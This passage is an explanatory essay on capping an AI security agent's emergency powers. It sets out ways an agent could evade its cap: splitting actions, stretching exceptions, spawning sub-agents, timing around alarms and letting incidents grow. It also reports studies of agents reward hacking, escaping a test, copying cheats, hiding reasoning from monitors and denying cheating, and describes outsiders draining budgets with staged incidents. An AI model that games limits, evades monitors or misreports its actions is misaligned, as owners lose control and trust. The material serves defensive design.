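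The separate monitor should therefore decide what counts as an intrusion. The company could also require the agent to name evidence for each claim, such as the stolen account and the first machine the intruder reached, so that an engineer can look for it in the morning. The engineer could then expose a false claim more easily and would have reason to look harder at a vague one.

### Small pieces and long exceptions

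If the company lets its agent isolate single machines at any time, the agent can take all 11 of a customer's machines offline one after another. That has the same effect as cutting off the network, but uses none of the emergency budget.

An agent may split a large action into small requests without trying to evade its cap, for example when it follows an intruder from machine to machine. The harm is the same either way, so the meter should count the combined effect. It could allow three isolated machines per customer and require an exception for the fourth. It should count every machine still offline, however long ago the agent made the request. Parkinson and colleagues designed their charge for borrowed permissions to account for splitting. The charge depends on everything the agent holds at that moment, so collecting permissions one at a time doesn't reduce it.

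An agent can also stay under its cap by making one exception last longer. Suppose the company counts one exception each time the agent opens a customer's files to trace an intruder, assuming this takes eight hours. If the access has no end date, the agent can keep it for 30 days, 90 times as long, and use it for routine work. Colombia's presidents did much the same with a state of siege that had no fixed end.

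A lease solves this only if each renewal counts as a new exception. The meter should also limit the total time for one incident, since after two eight-hour leases somebody at the company should be awake to decide whether the investigation still needs the files. An agent might also try to get a clean record by opening a new session, but under the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, only the owner can start the task that opens one.

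### Spending through sub-agents

Many agents can start other agents and hand them part of the work. If an agent with five exceptions starts ten sub-agents and each gets five of its own, the total is 55. Parkinson and colleagues propose that sub-agents share their parent's budget and inherit the record of what it has read. That record can't track data that an agent passes to an unrelated agent, so a company whose agents exchange messages would also need an overall budget.

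Agents can overspend even a shared budget if they don't reserve each charge before they act. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this with three sub-agents that shared a cap of 60 units, and each call to a language model cost 23. In all 30 trials without reservations, all three calls went ahead and together cost 69 units.

Making sub-agents reserve units stopped the overspending, but each had to reserve 31 to be safe, so only one call went ahead. Giving each sub-agent a third of the cap also stopped it, but each share was 20 units, which was too little for any call. With a cap of 100, each share was 33 units and all three calls went ahead. Khan had set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the 30 trials show how the fault works but not how common it is.

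Khan also collected 110 reports about budgets from 21 open-source agent projects, including 63 confirmed overruns. The reports concern money spent on computing, and most describe faults rather than gaming. The largest group is 27 reports of agents that kept retrying. Another 12 involve software with no overall budget, and 11 involve work handed to several agents. Two people who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately, and Khan chose projects partly because they had such problems, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how often budgets fail.

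Retries could use up an emergency budget without protecting anyone. If the command to cut off a customer times out, the agent may send it five times and use five exceptions on one network. To prevent this, the meter can give each cut-off an identifier and count repeated attempts as one exception.

Two other faults are copying a budget and spending the same balance twice. Khan's remedy uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Spending consumes the old balance and returns a new one, and dividing a budget consumes the original. A program that copies a balance, or uses it again after passing it on, won't compile. The compiler rejected all nine faulty programs Khan wrote as a test. For a single agent, a four-line counter in Python controlled spending just as well.

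This protects against programmers' mistakes, but only in code that uses the budget. An agent that can run other code, or that finds a password for the same system, can act without reducing the balance. Khan acknowledges that client-side software can't stop callers outside its boundary. This is another reason to keep both the meter and the only passwords that can cut off a network outside the agent.

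### Staying below the alarm

Suppose the alarm goes off when an agent uses two exceptions within an hour or three within 24 hours. The agent could cut off one customer at nine on Monday and another at eleven, do the same on Wednesday, and use its fifth exception on Friday. It would use up its whole monthly budget in a week without setting off the alarm.

An agent that times its actions this way may leave a trace. If emergencies arrive independently, two of them are about as likely to fall 30 to 60 minutes apart as 60 to 90 minutes apart. A surplus of gaps just over an hour would suggest that the agent is timing its actions around the rule. But if the agent uses only a few exceptions a month, such a surplus could take years to stand out, so a notice for every use is still the safer check.

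When a budget has hundreds of small charges, the owner can review a random sample of charges of all sizes. If an agent hides 20 misuses below the threshold and the owner reviews a tenth of all charges, there is an 88% chance that the review includes at least one of the 20, though the reviewer still has to recognise it as misuse.

### Using more now to get a larger budget

Suppose the company sets each month's budget halfway between the previous budget and the number of exceptions the agent used. If an agent starts with a budget of five and uses only the exceptions it needs, about two a month, its budget would fall to about 3.5, then 2.75, then 2.4. It would end up near two, which is too few in a third of months. The agent could keep its budget at five by using five exceptions every month, whether or not it needed them.

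Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses it for managers whose targets rise after a good year. A manager who produces more earns a bonus now but faces a higher target later, so he holds back. If the planner adds half of any extra output to the next target and the manager discounts the future by 10% a year, an extra unit is worth only a sixth of its bonus to him. With an emergency budget, the incentive is to overuse exceptions instead. Under the halfway rule, one needless exception adds half an exception to the next month's budget, a quarter to the one after and so on, for an eventual total of one extra exception.

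An agent would have to care about later months to do this on purpose. Many agents keep little memory between tasks, and training that scores each task separately gives them no reason to try to increase a future budget. But the rule favours overuse even if no agent plans it, because a careless agent will end up with more authority than a careful one.

Counting only the emergencies that engineers confirm removes this incentive. An agent's ordinary limits can also ratchet upwards. Parkinson and colleagues would review permissions that an agent often borrows, so an agent could prompt a review by repeatedly borrowing a permission it doesn't need. The owner should check whether the agent could have completed the tasks it borrowed the permission for without it.

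### Letting a problem grow until it qualifies

A strict definition of an emergency can reward an agent for waiting. Suppose the meter allows the agent to cut off a customer's whole network only after the monitor has detected an intruder on three machines. While the intruder is on one machine, the agent can isolate that machine immediately. If the agent waits 15 minutes instead, the intruder might reach two more, and the agent can then cut off the whole network. An agent that was rewarded in training for ending incidents but not for preventing them could learn to wait.

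A reviewer who looks only at the moment of the cut-off would find a real intruder on three machines, approve the exception and perhaps refund it. Reviewers should therefore start with the first warning and ask what the agent could have done then within its ordinary limits. The company could refuse a refund if the agent skipped an obvious smaller step.

Waiting can also be sensible, since an odd login is often just an engineer working from holiday, and an agent may be saving its last exception. To find out why its agent waits, the company could replay the same intrusion with the threshold set at three machines in some runs and five in others. An agent that is waiting for better evidence should isolate the first machine at about the same time in both sets of runs. If it waits longer when the threshold is five, it is probably waiting for permission to use the larger power.

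### How often agents cheat

No published experiment seems to have tested these routes on an emergency budget. The closest evidence is on reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

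In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An agent willing to complete its task by harming others might also cut off a healthy customer to close an alert. But the tracker doesn't measure how often a model would misuse a scarce emergency power, so a rate of 0.8% on these tasks doesn't mean that 0.8% of the emergencies it declares would be false.

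*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating in all of AISI's evaluations of what models can do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which models have to find hidden strings of text by a permitted route. All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried shortcuts or actions that the rules forbade, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs.

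Training probably explains part of this. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a result, and the model can sometimes reach it by forbidden means. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an extreme case from July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. An agent with that habit would treat its cap as another obstacle, without any wish to harm its owner.

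### How cheating spreads between agents

A company with forty agents also has to consider what they learn from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could read a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

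Rejecting cheats only partly deterred the agents who later saw them. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In another experiment, a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The record may have suggested to agents that cheating was permitted, and a rejection removes that suggestion, but the record still shows them how to cheat.

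Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid didn't test emergency exceptions, but a log of granted exceptions could have the same effect as the record of accepted work. If one agent is granted a cut-off by calling a failed login an intrusion, other agents that read the log can cite the precedent and reuse the wording. They may do so before an engineer rejects the original claim in the morning.

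The company can hide such claims from its agents until someone has reviewed them. It can also let honest agents post warnings. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut that number to 12, and two cut it to 2. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Starting a fresh agent may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

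### Why an audit may not deter an agent

The budgets that Salim and colleagues designed for hospital staff relied partly on fear of punishment. Employees who used up their budget quickly were more likely to be audited, and those who failed an audit could lose money or their job. Deterring the employee who could sell records for €5,000 would take a 35% chance of detection if he stood to lose the proceeds and pay a fine, but a 70% chance if he stood to lose only the proceeds.

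An AI agent has no salary or career to lose, and the session that misused an exception has usually ended before anyone reviews it. Some models may still behave better when they expect a review, but an owner can't assume this, so Parkinson and colleagues rely on enforcing the budget.

A developer could give audits consequences by training the model on their results, but this may teach it either to misuse fewer exceptions or to hide misuse better. Vaid cites earlier work in which developers added a monitor's verdict to the training reward, and agents under strong pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

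Reviewers also can't count on an agent to admit that it got around its cap. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in AISI's tests wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. The agent's own account is therefore useful mainly for finding claims that the meter's and monitor's records contradict.

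## Incidents manufactured by outsiders

Outsiders can fool even an agent that never tries to get around its cap. A manufactured incident is a real or apparent emergency that someone brings about to make the agent use an exception. An outsider may do this to use up the budget, so that the hosting company's agent has no cut-offs left when he actually breaks in. Or he may want the cut-off itself because of the harm it does. For example, he might be extorting the customer or working for a competitor.

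To do either, an outsider doesn't have to take control of the agent, as the attacker did with the coding assistant. He only has to influence what it sees, much of which is written by strangers. *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, a 2026 design for a system that investigates intrusions, assumes this. Whoever sends a request to a server chooses its wording, and an accurate log copies that wording exactly. Invented signs of an intrusion can then reach an engineer in a report from software she trusts.

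*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which crafted requests left misleading records that led agents running IT systems to compromise their own clusters. Cleaning the records before the agents read them blocked the attack without hurting normal performance. But cleaning can only remove text that an outsider wrote, so it leaves accurate records of an outsider's actions, such as 500 failed login attempts.

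*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) lets a model choose only from a fixed list of responses, while other software builds and checks the commands. An outsider then can't get the agent to run a command the outsider wrote, but may still get it to run a permitted one against the wrong machine. In a factory, that could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller.

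### Why the size of the budget can't solve both problems

A larger budget of exceptions costs an outsider more to drain but allows more harm. Suppose a false incident costs him €200 to stage (an invented figure) and always works. Draining a budget of *N* exceptions then costs him *N* × €200, or €1,000 for five and €2,000 for ten. If he wants the cut-offs themselves, the company can lose up to *N* × €16,000, or €80,000 with five exceptions and €160,000 with ten.

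Notices to engineers change this somewhat. At the earlier 30% chance that each notice reaches someone, the chance that nobody steps in is 17% after five cut-offs and 3% after ten. Doubling the budget therefore makes a successful drain much less likely. An outsider who wants outages would cause an average of 2.8 with a budget of five and 3.2 with a budget of ten, though the worst case still doubles from five outages to ten.

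Parkinson and colleagues class draining a budget as an attack on availability rather than a safety failure. That is reasonable for a coding assistant, which merely stops working. But an emergency budget exists to stop harm, so when it is empty, the intruder moves on to the next customer and the agent has no emergency exceptions left to stop the attack.

### How fake websites can drain a privacy budget

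The most detailed measurements of draining come from web advertising. W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft from the web's main standards body, would let advertisers count purchases that follow an ad without tracking individual people. Each browser keeps a privacy budget for every website, which limits what that site can learn about the user in a week. Another limit covers all sites together, in case some pool what they learn. An attacker could cheaply register fake websites and use up the shared limit, leaving honest advertisers with empty reports.

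*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated this attack on a month of real advertising traffic from 1.4 million devices. The shared limit was eight times the limit for one site, so eight fake sites could use up a browser's budget in a single visit. The simulated attacker controlled the ten busiest sites and 25 fake ones. Without protection, the median error in advertisers' counts rose from 5.2% to 48.5%.

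The defence gives each site a quota of the shared budget and lets one user action, such as a click, open quotas for at most two sites. This reduced the error under attack to 5.5%. It works because an attacker can easily create fake sites but can't easily get real people to click. Against an attacker who knew how much of every quota remained, the error was still about 29% when he controlled the ten most popular sites, and 10.9% when he controlled those ranked 41st to 50th.

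The quotas also had to be the right size. At a quarter of the default, the quota on sites that show ads blocked so many honest reports that the error was 14.0% with no attack. The ordinary attacker raised the error to 12.5% at one and a half times the default, and to about 20% at two and a half times.

Tholoniat and colleagues rejected a simple rate limit because an attacker can spread requests out. The hosting company's ten-minute wait between cut-offs has the same weakness. It would slow down an attacker in a hurry, but not one who staged one incident a day from Monday to Friday.

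The company's nearest equivalent of a fake website is a cheap new account. If an outsider stages incidents on servers he rents, the cut-offs hurt no real customer but still use up exceptions. The company could make all accounts less than three months old share a single exception. Honest new customers would then have less protection, and the outsider might try to get into an older account instead.

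### Forged emergencies at technology companies

Technology companies usually require a subpoena or a judge's order before they give police a customer's data, but they may waive this requirement in an emergency. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave out addresses, phone numbers and similar details in response to forged emergency requests, according to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers Who Used Forged Legal Requests* (2022), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

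Apple received 1,162 emergency requests in the second half of 2020 and provided data for 93% of them. Meta received 21,700 in the first half of 2021 and provided some data for 77%. These figures don't show how many requests were forged, and one would expect a high rate if most were real. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B told Bloomberg that staff had often saved lives because they were free to respond quickly.

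A cap on disclosures would have done little to prevent the harm, since one disclosure can be enough to cause it. 404 Media reports that Verizon gave a woman's address and phone logs to an alleged stalker who posed as a police officer and wrote from a ProtonMail address. He then drove, armed with a knife, to where he thought she lived. A daily cap would also have let attackers use up the allowance with forged emergencies, delaying the response to real kidnappings.

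Checking the source isn't always enough either. Discord confirmed that a request had come from a genuine police account, then learned that someone had hijacked the account. Such accounts sold for $10 to $50, according to the head of another security firm. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warns that criminals use urgency to cut the checks short. Some forged requests said that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company replied immediately, but PayPal refused a forged request that came with a case number and a legal code.

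The FBI recommends contacting both the sender of a request and the authority it supposedly comes from. If the sender's account is hijacked, only the second check helps, and only if the company looks up the authority's number itself. The hosting company's agent should likewise confirm an alarm through a channel the alarm's sender doesn't control.

### Splitting the budget between sources

Suppose one monitor watches logins, another watches network traffic, and either can trigger a cut-off. Each normally reports one real emergency a month. If they share a budget of five exceptions, an outsider who can fool the login monitor can use up all five. If three are reserved for the login monitor and two for the traffic monitor, the outsider can use up only three.

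Even when nobody attacks, the split makes the company refuse real emergencies more often, because one pool can run out while the other has exceptions left. If emergencies are independent and average one a month in each pool, the Poisson formula gives a 98.1% chance that three exceptions are enough and a 92.0% chance that two are. Both pools are sufficient in 0.981 × 0.920 = 90.2% of months, so the company refuses at least one real emergency in the other 9.8%. With a single pool of five, it does so in 1.7% of months.

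Keeping one pool but letting neither monitor use more than three of the five exceptions is a better compromise.

| Five exceptions arranged as | Months with a refused emergency, without an attack | Exceptions left after one false source has used all it can |
|---|---|---|
| One pool | 1.7% | 0 |
| Pools of three and two | 9.8% | 2 or 3 |
| One pool, at most three per source | 4.1% | 2 |

If a refused emergency costs €50,000 and a false cut-off €16,000, separate pools cost about €5,400 more than a single pool in an ordinary month, but save €75,000 to €94,000 in a month when an outsider drains one of them at the start. Separate pools save money overall if such attacks happen more often than about once in 15 to 18 months. The shared pool with a cap costs €1,600 more in an ordinary month and saves money overall if attacks happen more often than about once in four years.

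A cap per source can also block a real response. If an intruder reaches five customers and only the login monitor notices, the agent must stop after three, even though two exceptions remain. If each customer has one exception a month, an outsider can stage a false incident at the customer he plans to attack and use up that customer's exception with one trigger instead of five. Tholoniat and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could target their quotas in much the same way.

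A softer defence is to look for sources that produce an unusual share of the alarms. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests this check for data that steers an agent's choices, for example when one customer accounts for 90% of a tool's reported failures. The hosting company could send such cases to an engineer without blocking the agent, since a real outbreak may also begin with a single customer.

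### Requiring more than one kind of evidence

British police cap false calls from each alarm and also require corroboration. According to NSI, which certifies alarm companies, police respond to a monitored alarm only if the system has confirmed it or a person at the scene reports a crime in progress. After three false calls in any twelve months, they stop responding to that alarm. 4NI's *RUC change policy to ensure fewer false alarms* describes a Northern Ireland rule from October 2001 that required a second sensor to confirm the first in every new system. Owners who lost police response could get it back by upgrading to such a system and paying a fee.

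IFSEC Global reports that false alarm calls to UK police fell from 1,188,386 in 1995 to 85,146 in 2020, while the number of registered alarms almost doubled. Burglaries at properties with approved systems also fell, from 135,990 to 11,109, so the stricter rules did not obviously help burglars. But much else changed in those 25 years, and we can't tell from the totals how much the rules contributed. FMJ points out that a site that loses its police response is more vulnerable. A burglar who could cause three false alarms would end that response before breaking in.

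Corroboration helps most when the same trick can't set off a false alarm in every sensor. Suppose each of the hosting company's monitors detects 90% of real intrusions in time, and an outsider has a 30% chance of making it report a fake one (invented figures). If the monitors succeed and fail independently, the company has the following choices.

| The agent may act if | Real intrusions that qualify | False incidents that qualify |
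|---|---|---|
| One chosen monitor reports an intrusion | 90% | 30% |
| Both of two monitors do | 81% | 9% |
| At least two of three monitors do | 97% | 22% |

Requiring both of two monitors to agree protects best against false incidents but misses nearly twice as many real intrusions as relying on one. With two real emergencies a month, the extra misses would cost the company about €9,000 a month. An outsider could also stop any response by silencing either monitor. The two-of-three rule catches more real intrusions than a single monitor. An outsider would have to silence two monitors to defeat it, but could also choose which two to fool.

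The figures are much worse if the monitors aren't independent. Two programs that read the same log may both accept the same false entry, so they count as one source. Adding a language model that reads their reports helps little for the same reason. One planted instruction can also push many agents towards the same action. The company would do better to combine a record of logins with a measurement taken elsewhere, such as traffic at a network switch.

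Waiting for a second monitor also gives an intruder more time. If he reaches a new customer every five minutes, a ten-minute wait lets him reach two more. The company could let the agent cut off a customer for ten minutes when one monitor reports an intrusion, and extend the cut-off only if a second confirms it. If a cut-off costs €2,000 an hour, a false alarm would then cost about €330 instead of €16,000. This doesn't work for actions that do all their harm at once, such as deleting data or disclosing an address, so the agent needs corroboration before taking them.

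### Reserves, refunds and secrecy

The company could keep two of the five exceptions in a reserve that only a person can release. An outsider who fools every monitor could then use up only three. But if nobody is available to release the reserve, the agent has just three exceptions, and at least one real emergency goes unanswered in 14.3% of months. An outsider could strike on a holiday, when the engineer may be away, or call the engineer and pretend to be a desperate customer who needs the reserve released. Having a person in the process doesn't guarantee a careful check. TechSpot, citing Wired, reports that Charter Communications gave out a man's name, home address and phone numbers within minutes of receiving a forged police email. TechRadar's *Hackers posing as law enforcement are tricking Big Tech* says that companies now use portals that vet whoever makes a request. The hosting company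 could likewise accept requests to open the reserve only through its own system, never by email or phone.

If an outsider drains the agent's budget with false incidents, the company can refund the exceptions, but only after engineers have proved that the incidents were false. If the outsider wanted the outages, though, a refund lets him cause more. Five false cut-offs of healthy customers may already have cost €80,000, and restoring all five exceptions would expose the company to another €80,000 in losses the same month. The company should therefore refund only the difference between the amount charged to the budget and the actual loss. If the agent cut off five servers that the outsider had rented himself, the loss was close to zero and the company can safely restore almost the whole budget. It should block the accounts he used before doing so, or he will drain the budget again.

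An outsider may be able to tie up a shared budget without the agent completing an exception. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler warn that attackers could hoard reservations, which set budget aside before anyone acts. Reservations should expire within minutes if the action doesn't go ahead.

Keeping the remaining budget secret makes it harder for an attacker to plan how to drain it. In the *Big Bird* simulation, an attacker who knew every remaining quota raised the error to 28.6%, compared with 5.4% for one who chose fake sites at random. Part of that gap arose because the informed attacker could also recognise every returning user. W3C's draft also requires that a site be unable to tell whether its request exceeded a shared limit.

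The hosting company would find this harder, because anyone can see whether a customer's website is offline. An outsider who stages an incident on his own server learns from the result whether the agent still had an exception. The company could draw each month's budget at random from three to seven, so that he couldn't know in advance how many incidents he needed. The average would still be five, but the company would refuse an exception for at least one real emergency in 4.4% of months instead of 1.7%, and the worst case would rise to €112,000. The outsider could also keep staging incidents until one didn't lead to a cut-off.

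Secret or random rules about evidence may work better. If the meter sometimes requires a third monitor, and outsiders can't tell when, they can't be sure that fooling two will be enough. The engineers have to know the rule, though, or they may mistake a deliberate refusal for a fault. Some real emergencies will also happen to get the stricter check and fail it. A secret threshold for cluster alarms won't block real emergencies, because it only determines when to wake people, not whether the agent may act.

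### When an attack pays

To drain a budget of *N* exceptions, an outsider has to stage about *N*/*p* incidents, where *p* is the chance that each one works. If each costs him *c*, an empty budget is worth *V* to him and *q* is the chance that nobody intervenes, draining pays when

*q* × *V* > *N* × *c* / *p*.

Suppose an empty budget is worth €30,000 to an outsider and each false incident costs him €200. With a budget of five exceptions, *q* is 17%, so he can expect to gain about €5,000 before costs. If he has to fool one monitor, with a 30% chance of success, draining the budget costs about €3,300, so it is worth trying. Under the two-of-three rule it costs €4,600, which is still slightly profitable. If he has to fool both of two monitors, it costs €11,000, which is more than he can expect to gain. A budget of ten would also stop him, even with one monitor, because his expected gain would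 fall to about €850. If he notices that someone has intervened and gives up early, he spends less, but the conclusions in this example stay the same.

Exploitation is profitable when *p* × *g* is greater than *c*, where *g* is what each false cut-off is worth to the outsider, whatever the size of the budget. Suppose an outage is worth €1,000 to an extortionist. For each €200 he spends, he expects €300 with one monitor to fool, €216 under the two-of-three rule, and only €90 if he must fool both of two monitors. Better evidence therefore deters both kinds of attack, while a larger budget deters only draining and gives a successful extortionist more outages to profit from.

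The way a budget refills also affects how easily an outsider can empty it and how long it stays empty. A bucket that holds two cut-offs and regains one every six days can be emptied with only two successful false incidents, but the outsider then has less than six days to act before it regains one. Keeping it empty for thirty days would take about seven incidents. A monthly budget of five takes more incidents to drain but can then stay empty for weeks. The bucket suits a company that expects patient attackers, while the monthly budget suits one whose attackers would have to move quickly.

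The company can estimate *p* by staging harmless false incidents itself, but *c* and *V* depend on outsiders it doesn't know. The forged police requests suggest that *c* can be very low. A hijacked police account cost as little as $10, and the FBI found a criminal offering $100 lessons in making such requests. The company has more control over *V*. If an engineer reliably answers the phone when the budget runs out, an intruder gains little by draining it, however cheaply he can do so.
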